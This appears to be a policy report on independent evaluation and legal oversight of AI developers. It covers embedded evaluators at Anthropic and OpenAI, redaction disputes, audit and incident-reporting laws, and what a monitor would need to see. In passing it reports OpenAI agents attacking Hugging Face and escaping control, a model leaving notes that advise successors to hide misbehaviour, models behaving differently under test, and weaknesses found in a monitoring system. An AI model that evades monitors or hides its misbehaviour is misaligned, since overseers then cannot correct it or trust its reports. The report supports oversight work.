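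A monitor could reduce the risk of bias by having models from two developers read the same records. If each model independently missed 20% of the important passages, together they would miss only 4%. Models trained in similar ways probably miss many of the same things, so the real improvement would be smaller. A developer would also object to sending its internal records to a rival's model, but the monitor could avoid this by running a model with published weights on the developer's own machines.

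### Redaction and goodwill

OpenAI could remove any unpublished information from the public report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, though the investigators' private report contained more than 100. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used, which bear directly on why the agents behaved as they did. The investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to four rounds of OpenAI's comments on drafts.

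The four companies in METR's assessment had no right to approve the final report. METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval. However, each company could redact its own information and could withdraw without public notice before approving what METR would disclose, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment.

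Critics say that no other industry would call this independent, because the company decides whether the reviewers come back. "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation," one reader commented under METR's summary of the four-company assessment. When OpenAI later agreed to longer assessments by METR and three other groups, Mother Jones similarly argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what it covered. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms METR has published support the point.

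Wijk and colleagues at METR wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and computing, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Its main safeguard is a statement at the top of each report on whether the company removed anything important to the conclusions without disclosure. In its OpenAI report, METR said the company had not.

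That safeguard depends on METR's judgment of what is important, which readers cannot check. But METR was willing to say something uncomfortable in its November study of Anthropic, disclosing that the company had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

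Redaction probably harmed the OpenAI review less than the limits on its scope did. METR said the redacted passages would not have changed its conclusions, but the scope excluded questions such as how the behaviour arose and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. Goodwill also helped, as OpenAI first offered two days and 80 transcripts but eventually provided nearly all the relevant records.

A court-ordered monitor would not depend on the company's goodwill for access, and could give prosecutors findings that the company wanted to keep from the public. McCandlish's objection would then apply only to the published version of the findings. The monitor would still need the company's engineers to explain the records, as METR did when it spoke with nine of OpenAI's researchers.

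## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, METR's researchers had access to OpenAI only as long as the company kept inviting them back. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised longer-lasting access, with outside evaluators working inside the company much as employees do. METR has since published a report from inside Anthropic. As of early December, the evaluators OpenAI chose do not appear to have published anything under their new agreements.

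### The September promises

In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei urged AI companies to slow the rate at which their models improve and promised that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators. This was the first step in his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would also host them (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

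Both companies described giving evaluators access like an employee's. An outside tester usually receives a model and documents the company selects, whereas an employee can search the code, read colleagues' messages and ask another team why it cancelled a test, without anyone first deciding that the question is relevant. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators could observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to staff.

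On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI describe its promise of outside assessment slightly differently. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that the signatories pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". OpenAI says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

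Neither description mentions employee-like access. A developer could probably keep this promise by hiring an accounting firm to confirm that its controls exist, much as Grant Thornton audited BP's compliance with its EPA agreement. The accord is also voluntary and legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work inside the company. They have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR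 researchers employee-level access*).

Evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture (the design of the neural network). Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six METR evaluators also work in isolation from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their findings.

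Because METR cannot see privileged material, Anthropic could withhold the investigation of a serious incident from it, as GM could withhold engineering analyses from its monitor.

Reuters reported that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and disclose any redactions or limits on access. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations.

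Under the terms announced the next day, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
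- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge.
- The third tier adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to the second tier's.

Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review. It is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

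### What the first report left out

On 5 November, three weeks after the announcement, METR published its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Monitors usually take much longer to publish a first report. But the study's terms were less generous than those Anthropic had announced. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. The two organisations may have agreed these terms separately.

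Anthropic used that right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Of the restricted categories reported in October, only model architecture comes close to covering this. If this becomes an accepted reason for redaction, the grounds will not be narrow, because almost any detail of how a developer trains its models could help a competitor.

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, much of which had several plausible readings. METR and Anthropic researchers were both very unsure about it. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, but would have needed to see it.

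Prosecutors who received a monitor's full evidence could ask a second expert to check the interpretation, which would be especially useful when the monitor's experts were uncertain.

### Bank examiners and the size of the team

Anthropic compares METR's researchers to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators keep examiners on site to catch dangerous behaviour early.

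Unlike an AI developer, a bank doesn't choose its examiners, and they work for agencies that can order it to change. METR can only publish its findings and try to persuade developers. It can publish more freely, though, because bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He contrasted Anthropic's arrangement with that of large banks, which get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established practice. Krell also pointed out that people with an employee's access have as much to read as an employee, including training records, incident reports and test results. He expects six people who are also designing their own tests to spend most of their time keeping up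 with that reading.

He is probably right about the workload, since Microsoft's technical committee needed far more people just to check documentation. METR's first report from inside Anthropic focused on one question, a sensible choice for a small team, but it was not a general inspection of the company. It provides little evidence, for example, that Anthropic's test environments are secure.

Krell still preferred the scheme to nothing, and called it a pilot. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, welcomed it without reservation in the same collection of comments. The closest Anthropic has come to answering the complaint about size is to start bringing in more evaluators, but none of the others yet has METR's access, and the largest is also an important customer.

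### Accenture as evaluator and customer

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will attack new models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, which could pay for a much larger team than METR's.

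The objection is that Accenture has several reasons to keep Anthropic happy. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If an Accenture evaluator recommended delaying a new model, Accenture's own programmers might have to wait longer for a tool they wanted.

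A month later, Anthropic published its requirements for evaluators, which include owning no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture's fees may be a small part of its income, but a firm whose staff rely on Claude Code would have trouble showing that it doesn't depend on Anthropic operationally. It would probably also fail the Justice Department's conflict rules for monitors, which exclude candidates with an interest in the company.

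Anthropic's answer on payment is reasonable but incomplete. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. It doesn't address Accenture's position as a customer, which pooled funding wouldn't change. By October, Anthropic was describing all its partnerships except METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that some critics see conflicts of interest like those in accounting, where companies choose and pay their own auditors, and want governments to regulate the developers instead. According to the same article, METR's money comes from individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies. The concern about payment therefore doesn't apply to METR, but Anthropic still chose it.

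### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors on 16 November, the day California sued it. It promised them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI presented the scheme as support for its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge, and thinks the scheme plausibly meets the accord but falls short of the pledge.

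Two outsiders, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had already found several new vulnerabilities that autumn in OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its internal agents. They spent three weeks attacking the system, METR reported on 22 October. That was a clear improvement on the six days OpenAI had given the Hugging Face investigators.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has the most fully described role. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, though it has not announced a start date. They will look for subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions, for example by weakening the controls on itself or its successors. OpenAI found similar behaviour while training GPT-5.6 Sol, which began leaving notes advising future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users, according to UA.News'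 *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

### Testing four claims about subversion

Apollo will examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo's researchers can check the claim about training by reading a model's attempts at its practice tasks, along with the score for each attempt and the written reasoning where available. Suppose a model had to fix a program and disabled a logging tool along the way. If the grader scored only the repair, training would have made the model slightly more likely to disable logs. A tester who saw only the finished model might never provoke that behaviour, especially since Apollo and OpenAI found in earlier work that models can behave differently when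 they know they are being tested.

Apollo Research argues that tests on the final checkpoint are not enough to detect a scheming model, and that outsiders should also examine the later stages of training. Such a review can cover checkpoints, training tasks, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. It can also expose a misleading test score. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, says outsiders need this material to tell whether a developer trained a model to do well on a particular test of shutdown resistance (TecnoAndroid, *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*).

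The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detection. If a model attempted subversion three times and the monitors caught one attempt in five, there would be about a 51% chance (0.8^3) that they missed all three, in which case OpenAI could truthfully report that it had seen no attempts. If the monitors caught nine in ten, the chance would be one in a thousand. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detection, so readers should be able to weigh the record of internal use against the quality of the monitoring.

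Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. A monitor would have to judge whether managers responded reasonably to a warning, and none of the four claims addresses that. Apollo may still learn something about it from the records it will see of how OpenAI's staff intervened in training.

### Approved employees and attestations

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. If an employee not on the list approaches Apollo, its researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report.

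Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless it can verify the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that during a dangerous test, nobody had switched on the software that scans models' reasoning, as happened before the Hugging Face attack. Apollo could probably confirm this from the records, because it has access to monitoring systems. But if the engineer says a manager informally told the team to ignore an alert, there may be no record. Apollo could then publish the claim only if OpenAI confirmed it.

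The rule has a fair purpose, since an employee can be wrong or bear a grudge. Apollo's right to report a refusal also gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate. But readers learn much less from a statement that the company declined to confirm something than from the information itself.

OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It can also request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it has agreed not to withhold or redact information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had removed a damaging passage to protect confidential information or to avoid criticism.

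### METR, Goodfire and Transluce at OpenAI

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Its researchers can query checkpoints from the run, read records of the model's attempts in training and testing, and see what the monitors flagged. METR sets its own priorities within those limits and can change them as it learns more. In August, by contrast, its investigators had seven agreed questions to answer.

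OpenAI still chose the run. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI says the work will be "less expansive" than the assessment METR proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR had said evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of the monitoring system, following the one in October.

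Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than outside assessment. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire's role is still closer to a consultant's than a monitor's.

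Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main stage of training. It has access only to models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

### The two schemes compared

METR's arrangement at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI are the most fully described parts of each scheme:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
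| People | Six | Six |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months |
| Models | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can use, but not architectural details | Selected released and unreleased models, including checkpoints |
| Training data | Roughly what the risk teams can see | Data relevant to the four claims |
| Code | Roughly what the risk teams can see | Code relevant to the four claims |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages all staff to share information | Employees OpenAI has approved |
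| Internal messages | No exclusion reported | No access to Slack, the company's messaging system |
| Publication | No company veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Apollo reaches its own conclusions; OpenAI can request redactions and withhold attestations |

Both companies have admitted six evaluators. But METR's team at Anthropic can investigate any question outside a few excluded categories, while Apollo can examine only the claims that it and OpenAI agreed on beforehand. Anthropic's arrangement has a smaller advantage in how freely evaluators can publish, as the redactions in November showed.

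### The dispute over employee-like access

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's assessors had very narrow access. She said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, though such conversations help evaluators find their blind spots, and that none can read internal Slack messages.

The Hugging Face case supports her on both points. An evaluator who could read internal messages might have seen OpenAI's staff discuss in June whether to stop the hacking test, while one with access only to models and training data could have worked there for months without learning of the discussion.

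According to TecnoAndroid, many safety researchers, including Apollo's, think that permanent outside observers could have prevented the attack. That is plausible but far from certain. OpenAI's own staff saw warning signs and underestimated them, so the observers would have needed better judgment as well as access, and someone with the authority to stop the test. Neither company has publicly given its evaluators that authority.

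OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing safety claims.

OpenAI is right that standards are lacking, and Anthropic had said the same in September. But Altman had set one himself by promising employee-like access. The procedure for requesting more interviews also does little for employees who want to report a manager privately, because the request would identify them. At GM, employees could contact the monitor anonymously.

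The dispute sharpened after OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, who said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September message an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Boise State Public Radio gives no reason for the dismissals, and the OpenAI statement it quotes is about access. Outside evaluators lost a contact who knew both the systems and the earlier investigation, and the remaining employees may be more careful about what they tell the next team.

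The critics mostly object to the gap between the promise and the terms. Mowshowitz shares their complaints but still welcomed the scheme because OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners for valuable work. That is a fair assessment, but since the scheme is voluntary, OpenAI may also be free to stop after four months.

### What a court could order

A court could order much of what these companies have granted voluntarily. Microsoft agreed in a settlement to give a technical committee access to its staff and source code, but the court imposed similar access on Google after a trial, despite its objections. An order for an AI developer could also require it to provide checkpoints, training records, internal messages and enough computing power to run independent tests. The order would have to be tied to the violation in the case, so a court might more easily justify access to hacking tests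 than to everything an employee can see.

The order could also remove the restrictions that Apollo accepted. A monitor could choose whom to interview and include an employee's account in a confidential report without waiting for the company to confirm it. Courts regularly protect trade secrets by limiting who may read them, and could give the monitor access to model architecture on the same terms. Legal privilege is much harder to override, so a court would probably still let the company withhold privileged material.

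Other parts of the schemes depend on people's willingness to cooperate. A judge can forbid a company to punish employees who talk to a monitor, but cannot make those employees volunteer their concerns. Anthropic's encouragement of its staff to treat METR's researchers as colleagues may therefore be more useful than some of the formal rights, and a company under a court order would have less reason to give such encouragement.

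The evaluators would have to consent too. METR works with several competing developers at their invitation. If it became the court's monitor at one of them, the others might reasonably worry about how its researchers would use what they learned, even with an internal barrier like the one METR uses for its Anthropic team. A court could instead hire individual researchers, or ask METR to train the monitor's staff.

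## Review dates and triggers in AI law and company policy

Anthropic and OpenAI themselves decided when outside evaluators would start work and what they would see. Laws are beginning to set some of those dates. They either set a fixed interval, such as one audit a year, or use an event, such as a release or an accident, to trigger a review or report.

### One audit a year in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, each company must hire an independent auditor every year. California's and New York's frontier AI laws do not require this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois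 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Advocates had wanted audits in both laws, but the provisions were dropped, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

The law requires the auditor to be competent, which includes having "experience employing or contracting with individuals who possess technical expertise" in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had once hired two machine-learning consultants could arguably qualify, even if neither worked on the audit. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. It is unclear whether a large customer of the developer, as Accenture is of Anthropic, would have such an interest.

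The auditor mainly checks whether the company has complied with the part of the law that requires a published safety framework. In the framework, the company explains how it decides which abilities are dangerous, what it does about them, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. The auditor reports any material departures from the law's requirements and assesses the company's internal controls. This work is mostly procedural. If the company promises in its framework to run three hacking tests before each release, the auditor can check whether staff ran all three, but the law doesn't require anyone to judge whether the tests were good.

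The same part of the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. To check a company's claim that its model poses little risk, an auditor might therefore have to look closely at the evidence. However, the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest mistake based on a weak test might not be a violation.

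The auditor can see unredacted versions of published documents and other materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, though the company can forbid note-taking and copying. The law doesn't expressly mention interviews with staff or access to models.

The audit also has no deadline. A company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, but an auditor hired late in 2028 might not report until well into 2029. By then some of the audited models would probably be off the market. The state attorney general also receives a redacted copy, so the state may know little more than the public.

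### Reports after a release or an incident

Most other state requirements are for developers to report on themselves. Under SB 315, a developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and the largest developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. The largest must also send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, imposes much the same duties.

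California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law allow 72 hours. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the company learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The Illinois definition of an incident includes loss of control over a model and theft of model weights only if they cause death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face caused no physical injuries, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it as a loss of control. It might have had to report the attack as a case of a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

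The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer assesses a model's risks before release and sends a report to the EU's AI Office. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a better model is due within a month. It must also update the report if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example after further training.

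Of these arrangements, only the code generally requires outside testing as part of a release. Signatories must use independent evaluators alongside their own staff unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or the developer has searched early and still can't find anyone qualified. The second exception is realistic because few people can do this work, but a company that wanted to avoid outsiders might search less hard. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days, for major disruption to critical infrastructure, to 15 days for some other serious harms.

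### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would create the most detailed schedule so far. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It would require annual compliance audits of developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The audits would be much like the one in Illinois, but with access to staff and systems as well as documents.

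Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period would also need an "independent verification organisation". The Commerce Department would license these assessors after reviewing their methods and their staff's technical qualifications. The assessor would decide how often to report based on how the risks were changing, but would have to report at least every six months. Its work would include models that the developer used only internally.

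Unlike the Illinois auditor, these assessors would have to judge whether the company's precautions were good enough. The bill defines precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would have an expected loss of $100 million, and a company could easily claim far larger benefits. An assessor would therefore have to estimate a tiny probability that nobody can measure well and compare it with a sales forecast. A machine-learning researcher would be no better qualified than a lawyer to make that comparison.

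The company would have 14 days to respond to each report, and the assessor another seven to say whether the response was adequate. But the company would only have to state what it had done or planned to do. The bill leaves it to later regulations to specify when a company must make a correction.

Several events would bring a review forward:

- The assessor would have seven days to report once it concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, for example because a model had developed new abilities.
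- Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time, including after an incident or a substantial change to a model.
- If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional suspension would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. No monitor in the earlier cases had such a direct route to an official who could stop the work.

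Under the bill, developers would have 72 hours to report an incident themselves. An earlier draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Loss of control and theft of weights would count even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would almost certainly have covered the Hugging Face attack. It would also have covered many of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to California. With so many reports, officials might struggle to pick out the serious ones.

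An assessor's first report could arrive two years or more after the bill became law. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, companies would have a year after the first suitable assessor got its licence to hire one, and that assessor might take another six months to report.

The bill may not become law in this form. By 18 November it had 11 co-sponsors, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but it was still in committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January. Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would reportedly add audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

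The main legal dispute is over state laws. The original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers for audits, transparency and incident reports, and Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill could therefore cancel the Illinois audits before the first one took place. The new version, as outlined on 19 November, would keep state laws that are more protective, but its text had not appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

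Some developers support laws requiring outside review. OpenAI endorsed the bill's independent audits in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which calls for periodic outside evaluations and reports of imminent risk within 72 hours, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government would have to ask a judge to halt a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

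### What the companies require of themselves

Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous AI abilities, has called for a published risk report every three to six months. The first two came out in February and August, the longest gap allowed, and outsiders reviewed only parts of them.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties reviews to events. Staff must assess a model before its public release, when an update makes it unexpectedly more capable, and when a change in how OpenAI offers it, such as releasing the weights or letting customers retrain it, makes the earlier review out of date. An agent used only inside the company also needs a review if it is a large enough advance. These reviews go to a group of OpenAI staff, and the framework does not give outsiders the right to attend or repeat them.

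The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification in similar terms. Its examples are new ways to retrain a model, released weights and added features, all of which change how a company offers a model. A company that swapped in a more capable checkpoint under the same name might argue that this was not a substantial modification. Commerce would have to decide whether such a swap counts when it wrote detailed criteria.

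Earlier company policies tied new tests to growth in computing power. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for them at every twofold increase in "effective compute", meaning the computing used in training, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. Anthropic used a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind aimed for a sixfold one. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a trigger set at a multiple of m occurs every ln m / ln g years. With tenfold annual growth, that is about every 3.6 months for OpenAI's rule, 7.2 months for Anthropic's and 9.3 months for Google DeepMind's.

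This had an advantage, because a company that sped up would automatically have to test more often. But a model can also improve through better tools, more time to reason, or reinforcement learning that uses little computing compared with pre-training. Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore also required tests after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Anthropic later extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

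OpenAI dropped its twofold compute rule in 2025 and Anthropic now relies mainly on scheduled reports, probably because compute had become a poorer guide to what models can do. Lawmakers still use compute to decide which companies a law covers. This is sensible, since an imprecise cut-off does less harm there than in scheduling tests, where it can cause a test to be missed. The European code also lets developers use compute to schedule lighter tests during training.

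### What each trigger would miss

The rules set out above use four kinds of trigger: time, capability or compute, release, and incident.

| Rule | Time | Capability or compute | Release | Incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Developer summarises internal-use risks every three months | None | Developer's own report | Report in 15 days |
| Illinois SB 315 | Outside audit every year from 2028; internal-use summaries every three months | None | Developer's own report | Report in 72 hours |
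| European code | Developer updates its report every six months for top models | Developer chooses points for testing during training | Risk assessment, normally with outside evaluators | Report in two to 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Outside audit every year; assessment at least every six months for the largest | Assessor reports within seven days if new abilities undo an earlier finding | Developer's own report; officials may order an assessment | Report in 72 hours |

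Reviews held only on fixed dates can miss a problem that starts and ends between them. Only ten weeks passed between the agents' first use of their message board and OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, so the whole episode could have fallen between two reviews held six months apart. However, fixed dates have the important advantage that nobody has to notice a problem first. When Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were not running on its contractors' chats, no model had changed and the company knew of no incident, so only a routine check would have been likely to find the lapse.

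Capability triggers prompt a review when a model becomes stronger, but not when precautions become weaker, such as when a manager leaves monitoring software switched off. If the capability tests are poor, a model may also cross the threshold without triggering a review.

A release trigger comes too late for anything that happens during internal use. Two members of Congress introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency 30 days, or up to 60 with an extension, to examine a model before its first release or after substantial modifications. That might well keep a dangerous model from the public, but it would have done nothing about the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

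Incident triggers depend heavily on definitions. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began in a structured test and mostly involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that apparently prompted it.

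Regulators have defined reportable incidents more clearly in other industries. After its 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, Facebook had to document any incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users. It then had 30 days from discovering the incident to send the record to the commission and to the outside assessor who reviewed its privacy programme every two years. A company can count affected users, but nobody has an agreed way to measure how far a model has escaped control. GM's monitor and Microsoft's technical committee had to report suspected violations promptly, so people outside the company decided what to report.

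A good definition doesn't help if staff don't recognise what they are seeing. Under a 72-hour rule, the clock for the Hugging Face attack might not have started until OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

The FRONTIER Act's seven-day rule partly avoids this problem because it starts when the assessor changes its mind. However, the assessor would get access to records "upon request", so someone on its team would first have to know to ask about the message board.

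## What a monitor would need to see, and who could read it

A monitor's team has to know which records a developer keeps in order to ask for the right ones. These include the model's weights, checkpoints saved during training, logs of training and testing, the programs that scored the model's work, committee minutes and staff messages. Few people could make sense of all of them. Developers guard the weights most closely, but a monitor would need them for only a few questions.

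### Records and skills for each judgment

A monitor would have to judge the developer's evaluations, training decisions and releases, and each calls for different records and skills.

| Judgment | Main records | Who can read them | What a lawyer could establish alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does an evaluation show what the company says? | Every attempt the model made, the test settings, the checkpoint tested, unpublished results | Machine-learning engineer, statistician | Which tests staff planned, ran and reported; who signed the result; whether anyone changed the threshold afterwards |
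| Was a training decision reasonable? | Training logs, reward definitions, alerts, checkpoints from before and after, staff messages | Machine-learning engineer; security specialist if a model escaped | Who noticed the problem and when, who could have stopped the run, and what reason they gave for continuing |
| Should a release have gone ahead? | Release checklist, the safety team's advice, committee minutes, exceptions to the rules | Lawyer; engineer for the technical reasons | Who approved it, over whose objections and on what stated grounds |

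The model discussed earlier broke into a practice network on 12 of 100 attempts. A statistician would point out that, with 100 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 20%. If the company's threshold were 15%, the test could not show whether the model was above or below it. An engineer would check the 88 failures for refusals and time-outs.

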